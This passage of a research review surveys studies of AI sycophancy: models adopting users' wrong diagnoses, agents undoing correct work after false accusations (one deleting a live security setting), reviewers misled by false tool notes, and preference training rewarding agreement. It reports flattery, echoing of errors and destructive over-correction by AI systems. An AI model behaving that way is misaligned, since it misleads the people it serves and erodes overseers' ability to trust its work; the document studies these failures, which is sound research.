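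Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best. They adopted a closely related wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, and they rarely or never accepted a disease the researchers had made up. Their accuracy still fell by about 12 points on the easier set of cases when patients suggested a closely related disease. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the experiment may overstate the problem for people who use those modes.

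### When the model can act on the criticism

The consequences can be worse when the model is an agent that changes files or settings itself. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for faults in work that was correct. The agents had no access to the evidence needed to check the claim, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. Across 365 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 60%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement security certificate was available but still deleted the existing setting, which took the website's secure connection offline.

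Mao and colleagues then told two models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check. The share of damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly.

Basta and colleagues tested both refusals and approvals in a simpler task, in which a customer-support agent could change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of their seven models never broke this rule and accepted at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3, which had deferred to almost every user on exam questions. A clear rule and a reliable way to check whether it has been met seem to protect an agent even when the model is easy to persuade.

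Coding rarely offers such a simple check, but a more structured procedure can still help. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep a checklist of claims and follow a rule for when to revise. In four comparisons on one coding test, these agents reversed correct work less often after mistaken criticism. In one comparison, the rate fell from 17.0% to 4.2%. Their task success rate rose in three comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth, so the drop in reversals did not come simply from refusing to correct mistakes.

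### A model that reviews code with a tool

A language model can also be the reviewer and defer to another program. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in functions, which are short sections of code. The models were also given notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each with one version containing a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Some notes were deliberately false. A false assurance said that the code included a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm said that an existing check was missing.

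False assurances did more harm than false alarms. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared from 67% with true notes to 79%. An alarm led the model to look for the missing check and find it, while an assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. None of the 11 configurations that Liu and Gao tested did significantly worse with false alarms.

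This resembles the mammography results, in which Taib's readers handled false marks better than missing ones. Deepseek-chat could usually detect false assurances when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, refuting 76% of them and 79% of the false alarms.

Liu and Gao also tried a commit-first rule, similar to having a radiologist read the mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. Deepseek-chat judged the code without any notes, then saw the notes and reconsidered. When the notes contained false assurances, the rule raised the model's accuracy on flawed functions by only 5 points. It also raised accuracy by 5 points when the model saw all the true notes. Like the radiologists in Pesapane's study, the model could still abandon a correct first judgement. Liu and Gao tested the rule on only one model and did not repeat the test on new code.

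Checking the notes separately before the review worked better. Deepseek-chat compared each claim with the code, and the reviewer saw which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, but this could be due to chance. In an earlier test with deepseek-chat, removing the contradicted claims without mentioning them helped only about half as much as showing that they were wrong.

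## Experiments in which a person and a model influence each other

In most experiments on sycophancy, researchers write the user's side of the conversation in advance. These experiments can show that a model adopts a user's mistake, but not how the user then responds. A few recent studies had real people talk to a model, and recorded what they thought beforehand and what they decided afterwards. The participants were students and online volunteers solving problems or seeking advice, not professional reviewers checking a model's work.

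### How a wrong ranking comes back as advice

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, traced how people's mistakes entered a model's advice and then affected their decisions. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots did four survival exercises, in which they ranked items for an imagined emergency. They made a first ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. The researchers scored each ranking by how well its top six items matched a ranking by experts, giving more weight to the highest places. GPT-4o did not have the experts' ranking.

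People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice from GPT-4o. A first ranking that scored 0.1 lower was associated with advice that scored about 0.05 lower (b = 0.478, 95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.831), and each extra wrong item in the first ranking was associated with about a quarter of an extra wrong item in the advice. Final rankings were also worse when GPT-4o repeated a larger share of a person's wrong items (b = −0.092). On that estimate, someone whose errors were all repeated in the advice would score 0.09 lower on the final ranking than someone with none repeated. The advice itself would score 0.39 lower, so people did not simply copy it.

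These figures are consistent with a loop in which the person misleads the model and the model then misleads the person, but they don't prove that this happened. Koyuturk and colleagues did not measure what GPT-4o would have recommended without the person's input, a baseline that Lopez and colleagues included when they measured echoing by clinical models. If a person and GPT-4o would each get an item wrong on their own, it counts as a carried-over error even though neither influenced the other. Advice that contains more wrong items also scores lower almost by definition.

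Koyuturk and colleagues add that GPT-4o may have repeated the person's items only because a language model is more likely to produce words that are already in the conversation, and not to please her. Under either explanation, the model repeats the person's errors back to her.

After two of the exercises, everyone watched a short video about AI that warned of sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. Compared with the general tips, the training against sycophancy made GPT-4o much less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the place the person had given it (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it did not significantly change how many wrong items GPT-4o carried over or how accurate the final rankings were. The training may have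 made the advice look more independent than it was, since the same wrong items in a new order are harder to recognise as one's own.

### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

A model can also mislead someone through the examples it picks, even if every example is true. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, wrote down the rule they suspected, and rated how likely it was to be correct. They then received another sequence from GPT-5.1 and did the same, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two.

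The groups differed in how the model chose the later sequences. If someone suspected that the numbers increased by two, a model instructed to confirm her idea might show 8-10-12, and one instructed to contradict it might show 2-8-14. Another group saw random even numbers unrelated to their ideas, and another used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the model chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
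|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's idea | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's idea | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with ordinary GPT-5.1. Most of the people who saw random sequences failed too, but they could tell that something was wrong and became much less confident. With ordinary GPT-5.1, 94% ended with a wrong rule, yet people were on average slightly more confident than when they began, so they had less reason to look for help than people who knew they hadn't found the answer.

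Flattery does not seem to have been the main problem. In a fifth group, where the model was told to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1.

The fivefold difference comes from an exploratory comparison that the researchers had not registered in advance. One of the registered comparisons, between confirming and contradicting sequences, showed a clear difference in confidence but no significant difference in how many people found the rule. Contradicting one wrong idea may leave another intact. For example, 2-8-14 rules out steps of two but still fits a rule about equal steps. Participants also couldn't propose their own sequence and ask whether it fitted, which is how most people would test such an idea.

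### Why even a rational person can be misled

Batista and Griffiths argue that a person doesn't have to be lazy or biased to fall into this trap. Suppose someone is considering several hypotheses and believes each one, h, with probability p(h). She names one of them to the model, choosing it with a probability equal to her belief in it. The model then gives her an example, d, of the kind that her hypothesis predicts. She assumes that the example came from the real world and updates her beliefs with Bayes' rule:

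p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(d) is how likely she thought that example was, taking all her hypotheses together. Because the model draws its examples from her own hypotheses, in proportion to her belief in them, each example turns up exactly as often as she expected. Her average belief after seeing an example is therefore

Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] = p(h) × Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible examples. On average she ends where she started. The truth does not appear anywhere in the calculation, so nothing draws her towards it.

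An individual's confidence still grows. If 100 people each start by giving hypothesis A a 70% chance and hypothesis B a 30% chance, then after enough examples about 70 of them will be nearly certain of A and about 30 nearly certain of B, whichever is true. The average belief in A is still 70%. If the examples had come from the real world, nearly all 100 would have ended up certain of the correct hypothesis.

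Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to estimate how often this process leads to a firm false belief. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Their study had no human participants and rests on these assumptions:

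- A question has two possible answers, and the simulated person starts out thinking each equally likely.
- In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, picking each answer with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
- The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true answer 60% of the time, and tells her about one.
- An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
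- She assumes that every reply is impartial.

Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%) in favour of one answer or the other. She therefore becomes 99% certain of an answer once 12 more reports favour it than favour the other. With an impartial chatbot, she becomes 99% certain of the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, this happens half the time, because the outcome depends on which opinion she happens to voice first. In the simulations, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

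Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to reporting true evidence. This reduced the number of false beliefs but did not eliminate the effect of sycophancy. When the person states the wrong answer, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that answer, which is 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With the sycophantic chatbot, the person therefore hears more true evidence for the wrong answer than for the right one.

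They also told the simulated person that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she could estimate from its replies how often it was. This helped a great deal. She could detect very sycophantic chatbots, but those that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of replies still caused more false beliefs than an impartial one. Once warned, she was misled more by a chatbot that selected true evidence than by one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Similarly, a reviewer who checks that every source a model cites is real would not discover that it had left out the sources against her view.

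The simulated person learns about the question only from the chatbot, while most reviewers also have evidence that the model did not choose. A radiologist has the scan, for example, and a programmer has the code. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist sycophancy, but someone with other evidence could do better.

### Novices debugging with two assistants

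In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to ordinary work. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to fix two programs for training a model, each with four deliberate errors. They wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked for 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

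The students' programs improved much more with the less sycophantic chatbot. On a scale where 0% is the performance of the faulty program and 100% is that of the fully corrected one, the average improvement was 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one. The 5% improvement was not statistically significant. Yet the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference in how sycophantic they were.

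Bo and colleagues also went through the students' work step by step. They counted an interaction as over-reliance if a student put forward a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed it and the student then acted on it, so that both agreed on an error that began with the student. This happened in 47.4% of the interactions involving misconceptions with the highly sycophantic chatbot and in 3% of those with the other chatbot. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a chatbot that rarely confirms mistakes can rarely produce this kind of error. The performance of the students' programs does not depend on that definition.

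The less sycophantic chatbot was also better informed than an ordinary assistant would be. A separate language model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to whichever chatbot the student was using. The less sycophantic chatbot was free to correct them, while the highly sycophantic one had instructions to be sycophantic about them. An ordinary assistant without this information would probably have corrected fewer mistakes. The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using the highly sycophantic one was worse than using none.

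### A sycophantic model that still helped

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison with no chatbot, and their results are much more reassuring. They gave 1,510 people ten decision problems each, from a set of 30 that included estimating a tax bill, investing savings and sharing money with a stranger. After reading each problem, people said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot or talk to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The opening message, which people could edit, told the chatbot which way they were leaning, and conversations lasted about three minutes.

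Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. But the ordinary chatbot still drew people away from their leanings. The gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the ordinary chatbot than with no chatbot. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

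Two of the published conversations illustrate how this could happen. Both people were deciding how much of $3 to put into a shared fund, and both were leaning towards contributing little. One asked the ordinary chatbot to work out what everyone would receive in different situations, then contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other person to trust their instincts, and that person contributed nothing. Two conversations are weak evidence, but they show that an agreeable chatbot can still supply useful facts when someone asks for them.

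Seven of the 30 problems had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure accuracy on those. The table shows each chatbot's effect on the results in standard deviations, compared with no chatbot.

| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors on problems with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 or −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final answer on those problems | +0.14 | +0.17 |
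| Certainty about the final choice on other problems | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Confidence in the initial leaning, all problems | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The more sycophantic chatbot's estimated effect on errors is −0.10 in a simple comparison and −0.04 (not statistically significant) after adjusting for differences between people and problems. Neither analysis shows a significant difference between the two chatbots, although the adjusted one comes close (p = 0.09), so the more sycophantic version was not clearly worse for accuracy.

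Conlon and Schwardmann interpret people's increased certainty after talking to the ordinary chatbot as a sign that people had learned something useful. That interpretation is doubtful because the more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty at least as much without reducing errors any further. It also made people more confident in their initial leanings, although on average it did not push their choices further in that direction. A reviewer's certainty after consulting a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the consultation helped.

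As in the mammography studies, the average reduction in errors could hide harm in particular cases, such as when the model supported a person's leaning toward the wrong answer.

### Whether people prefer a model that agrees

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people trusted models that flattered them. This trust lets sycophancy do more damage. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those whose model affirmed them rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

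People also trusted the affirming model more. In two of the experiments, trust in its competence was 6% to 8% higher, trust in its integrity was 6% to 9% higher, and willingness to use it again was 13% higher. Participants often called it "objective" or "fair", even when it had only repeated their view. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a human and others that the same reply came from AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

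Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one given no special instructions, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They first tested the versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. The version instructed to prioritize accuracy finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. On another test, without pressure from a user, all four did about equally well.

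Two hundred people then each discussed contested topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They gave the accurate version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (an average of 3.73 versus 4.26 on a five-point scale). But people did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, 198 people each wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly.

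Naveed and Fain didn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in conversations about opinions, which had no correct answer. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of 5. This seems to contradict Cheng's results because the comparisons were different. Cheng's participants talked to a model that either approved or disapproved of them. In the other two studies, even the ordinary model was fairly sycophantic, and making it more so did not make people like it more. People seem to rate a model lower for contradicting them, but not much higher for flattering them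 more than they already expect. A reviewer's satisfaction with an assistant may therefore be a poor measure of whether it corrects her mistakes.

### Why the results differ

The main conflict among these experiments is that sycophancy harmed people's work in some and improved it in one. The strength of the sycophancy explains part of this. Bo's highly sycophantic chatbot validated ideas even after another model had identified them as mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of the 54 other models they compared it with. But their more sycophantic version was more one-sided than all 54 and still did no clear harm to accuracy, so strength can't be the whole explanation.

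The help a model could give besides agreement probably matters more. In the number task, GPT-5.1 could help only by giving an example that didn't fit the person's idea, and by default it seldom gave a helpful one. In the decision problems, a chatbot could explain the rules or do a calculation while still being agreeable. As in the simple arithmetic of two-way deference, a person can gain from a sycophantic model that knows more than they do. Professional reviewers often know more than these participants did, so they have less to gain from the model and may lose more by trusting its agreement.

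The order of speaking can't explain the conflict, because in both Bo's experiment and Conlon and Schwardmann's, people formed a view before the model answered and usually told it what they thought. Neither experiment tested what happens when people don't tell the model their opinions. The closest comparison is the group that saw random number sequences, whose beliefs had no effect on the evidence they received. That group did best, but the task was an artificial puzzle. Koyuturk's training encouraged people to leave their assumptions out of their prompts, but the model still carried over their errors.

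To find out how far this applies to professional review, researchers would need to give reviewers cases with known answers and randomly decide whether to show the model the reviewer's first opinion. They would also need to record the reviewer's and the model's answers before and after the exchange.

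## People judging a language model's answers, and training on their approval

Some experiments come closer to professional review because participants judge a model's answer to a question with a known solution. These experiments belong to scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways a weaker judge, usually a person, can reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. For example, a person with no medical training who checks a model's answer about surgery can't rely on her own knowledge, so she needs a procedure, or protocol, that exposes mistakes. In one protocol, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and she decides which is right.

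### Judges who know less than the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simpler protocols. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person guessed alone, questioned GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. Half also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

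The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but always copying the model's answer would have given 75%. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they were right more often when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but people did not improve significantly more when they read the arguments.

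People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong.

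The second experiment gave 106 freelancers in Britain more time and a way to check the model's answers. They worked through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half of the participants also saw research questions that the model had suggested for checking its answer.

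The suggested questions didn't help. People who saw them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. People moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But after 20 minutes of trying to verify a wrong answer, they were on average more confident in it than before. This was true even of a later group of 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

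*Confirmation Bias* (2026), a shorter version of the paper for the AAAI conference, quotes some of the participants' explanations. One person became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That is only good evidence if the search would probably have found something had the answer been wrong. Suppose that the model is right 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and that a search exposes a share d of its wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing,

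odds that the answer is right = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

If a search would expose one in five wrong answers, finding no error justifies raising one's confidence from 75% to only 79%. To justify 90%, the search would have to expose two thirds of wrong answers. The participants' searches were probably not that good. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

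Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment can't separate this from other causes, because both main groups saw the model's answer before they searched. Some questions may have been hard enough that a search would have misled people even if they hadn't seen the answer. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without any AI and also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 main participants. This group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but scores varied much less among people who had seen GPT-4's answers, as one would expect if they mostly ended up agreeing with it.

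Recchia and colleagues think deference becomes more likely when judges believe the model knows more than they do. Such a judge may defer without even seeing the model's answer, because she can guess what it would be. For example, someone assessing whether a powerful model is truthful about its own goals may already trust it because it is usually right about other things.

Recchia and colleagues also question an encouraging 2022 result from Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. On the factual questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. The message counts are not conclusive, because harder questions may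 also have taken longer to discuss. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage of working together would disappear once a model knew everything its reviewers knew. They therefore recommend comparing any new protocol with simply showing people the model's answer. Their own results come from old models, non-experts and very simple protocols, so they are weak evidence about full debates.

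### Physicians who checked the citations

Experts who can check a model's sources should be better at judging its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 physicians in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and passes what it finds to a language model (in this study, Llama 4 Scout). They judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, and could then change their own answers.

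Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how they responded when one party was right and the other wrong.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | Thought a citation supported CORA | Thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | Adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the physician | Abandoned the correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

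Relying on the citations was generally sensible. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But those percentages imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers on these questions had a citation that most of the physicians accepted, so checking whether a source appeared to support the answer would have missed nearly half of the errors.

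Physicians who already found CORA's wrong answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so their judgement of the citations may not have changed their minds. There were also only 23 cases. Randomly attaching different citations to the same wrong answer would be a stronger test.

CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying it. Based on the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, CORA was right in 67 of the 128 decisions that the physicians still got wrong. A colleague who reviewed every disagreement would have seen all 67. CORA was also wrong in the other 61, which include every case where it and the physician agreed on a wrong answer.

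### How approval becomes a reward

In ordinary review, a mistaken approval affects one decision. Developers also train models on people's judgements, and a mistake there can affect every later answer. Learning from human preferences usually goes like this:

1. A model learns to predict text, and developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
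3. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, so that the ones people prefer score higher.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

In the last step, the reward model scores the answers in the reviewer's place, and no person checks most of them. Its scores reflect her mistakes as well as her good judgement.

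Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. The usual formula for turning choices into scores is

share of raters who prefer agreement = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−gap)

where the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the gap is ln(55 ÷ 45), or about 0.2. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a gap. With only two answers, and training that works perfectly, their result reduces to

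odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

where β is the strength of the training, meaning how far the model may move from its starting point in pursuit of a higher score. The table applies this to a model that agrees 30% of the time before training.

| Strength of training (β) | Agrees, if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Agrees, if 45% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
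| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

A 55% majority among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees almost every time, because strong training favours the higher-scoring answer however small its lead. The same process removes sycophancy if the majority goes the other way. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% at a training strength of 10.

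A bias of this size is realistic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this was harmless, since raters should often prefer agreement when the user is right. For false claims about morality or relationships, raters in one collection preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In another collection, they preferred it 2 points less often. The size of the bias seems to depend a great deal on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge.

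Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also tested existing reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on those 30% to 40% of questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

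### When reviewers go by appearance

Raters don't need to like agreement for training to go wrong. Suppose that one answer is correct and another is flawed but polished. Reviewers who check carefully choose the flawed answer 20% of the time, while those who go by appearance choose it 65% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If h is the share of ratings that go by appearance, then

share choosing the flawed answer = 0.2 × (1 − h) + 0.65 × h

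This passes 50% when h exceeds two thirds. Training then favours the flawed answer over the correct one, and stronger training makes the problem worse. Below two thirds, training still favours the correct answer, even though many ratings are careless.

The next model would then produce more answers that look right, and reviewers would find its errors harder to spot. If that led more of them to judge answers by appearance, h would rise again. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a similar loop in agents that ask people to approve their plans. A tired person approves quickly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

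Sycophancy can contribute to the same feedback loop. If a model repeats a reviewer's mistaken belief and she approves the answer, the error enters the training data as an example of a good answer.

### What happened to earlier models

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that real ratings gave models a modest incentive to agree with the user. Across 15,000 pairs of answers, no single feature, including agreement with the user, changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The reward model for Claude 2 usually scored a helpful correction above a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Training increased some forms of sycophancy and not others. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that evaluators were worse at spotting a model's errors after the model had been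 trained on human approval.

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

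User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

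### Sycophancy in late 2026

Models have remained sycophantic since then. In July 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann reported that every model they compared gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views on 71.7% of questions in one standard test, where 50% would be neutral.

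Recent models differ widely in how much they defer to a user's opinion. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, after first checking how consistently each model answered a question on its own. A fairly confident opinion from the user shifted a model's answers about 40 percentage points more when they had been almost evenly split than when they had been consistent. Claude Opus 5 was the exception and didn't shift even when it was undecided. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 points even on questions it had answered consistently. An average score therefore understates the problem for a reviewer who asks about a borderline case, when a second opinion would be most useful.

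Newer evidence also casts doubt on the idea that human ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

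Approval may still have had an indirect influence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models wrote many of the example answers used for fine-tuning, and that those models had gone through preference training. A small model can learn to agree by copying a larger one that people rewarded for agreeing.

### Rewards that software checks

Developers now also train models on tasks that software can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Some people expect this to solve the problem, because a reviewer's beliefs can't affect the mark. This is largely right for the tasks themselves, because sounding convincing doesn't improve an answer's mark if the checker works correctly.

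The benefit doesn't necessarily carry over to conversations with users. Two of the three models that Yang and colleagues studied went through a final stage of training with automatically checked rewards. The table shows how sycophantic those two models were before and after that stage.

| Test of sycophancy | OLMo 3, before | OLMo 3, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers when challenged | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
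| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Affirms or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons, though most of the changes were small and may be noise. The first test is also imperfect, since *FIGS* (2026) reports that 9 of 40 answer changes that this kind of test counted as sycophantic were valid corrections. But nothing in the table suggests that checked rewards removed the tendency to agree.

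A likely reason is that an ordinary mathematics problem doesn't include a user who believes the wrong answer, so training on it doesn't reward the model for resisting one. Developers could add such users to the problems and reward only correct answers. They would also need to include users who are right, or the model might learn to ignore what users believe.

Many of the answers that people review can't be checked automatically, including most hard diagnoses and legal judgements. Even where a check exists, it may be incomplete. A program can pass every test and still contain a fault the tests don't cover, and a reviewer who sees that it passed may look less carefully.

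### Changing the training

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its main training methods to steer models away from sycophancy. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when users seemed to like the model. These checks make another such release less likely, but they don't remove the incentive for sycophancy during training.

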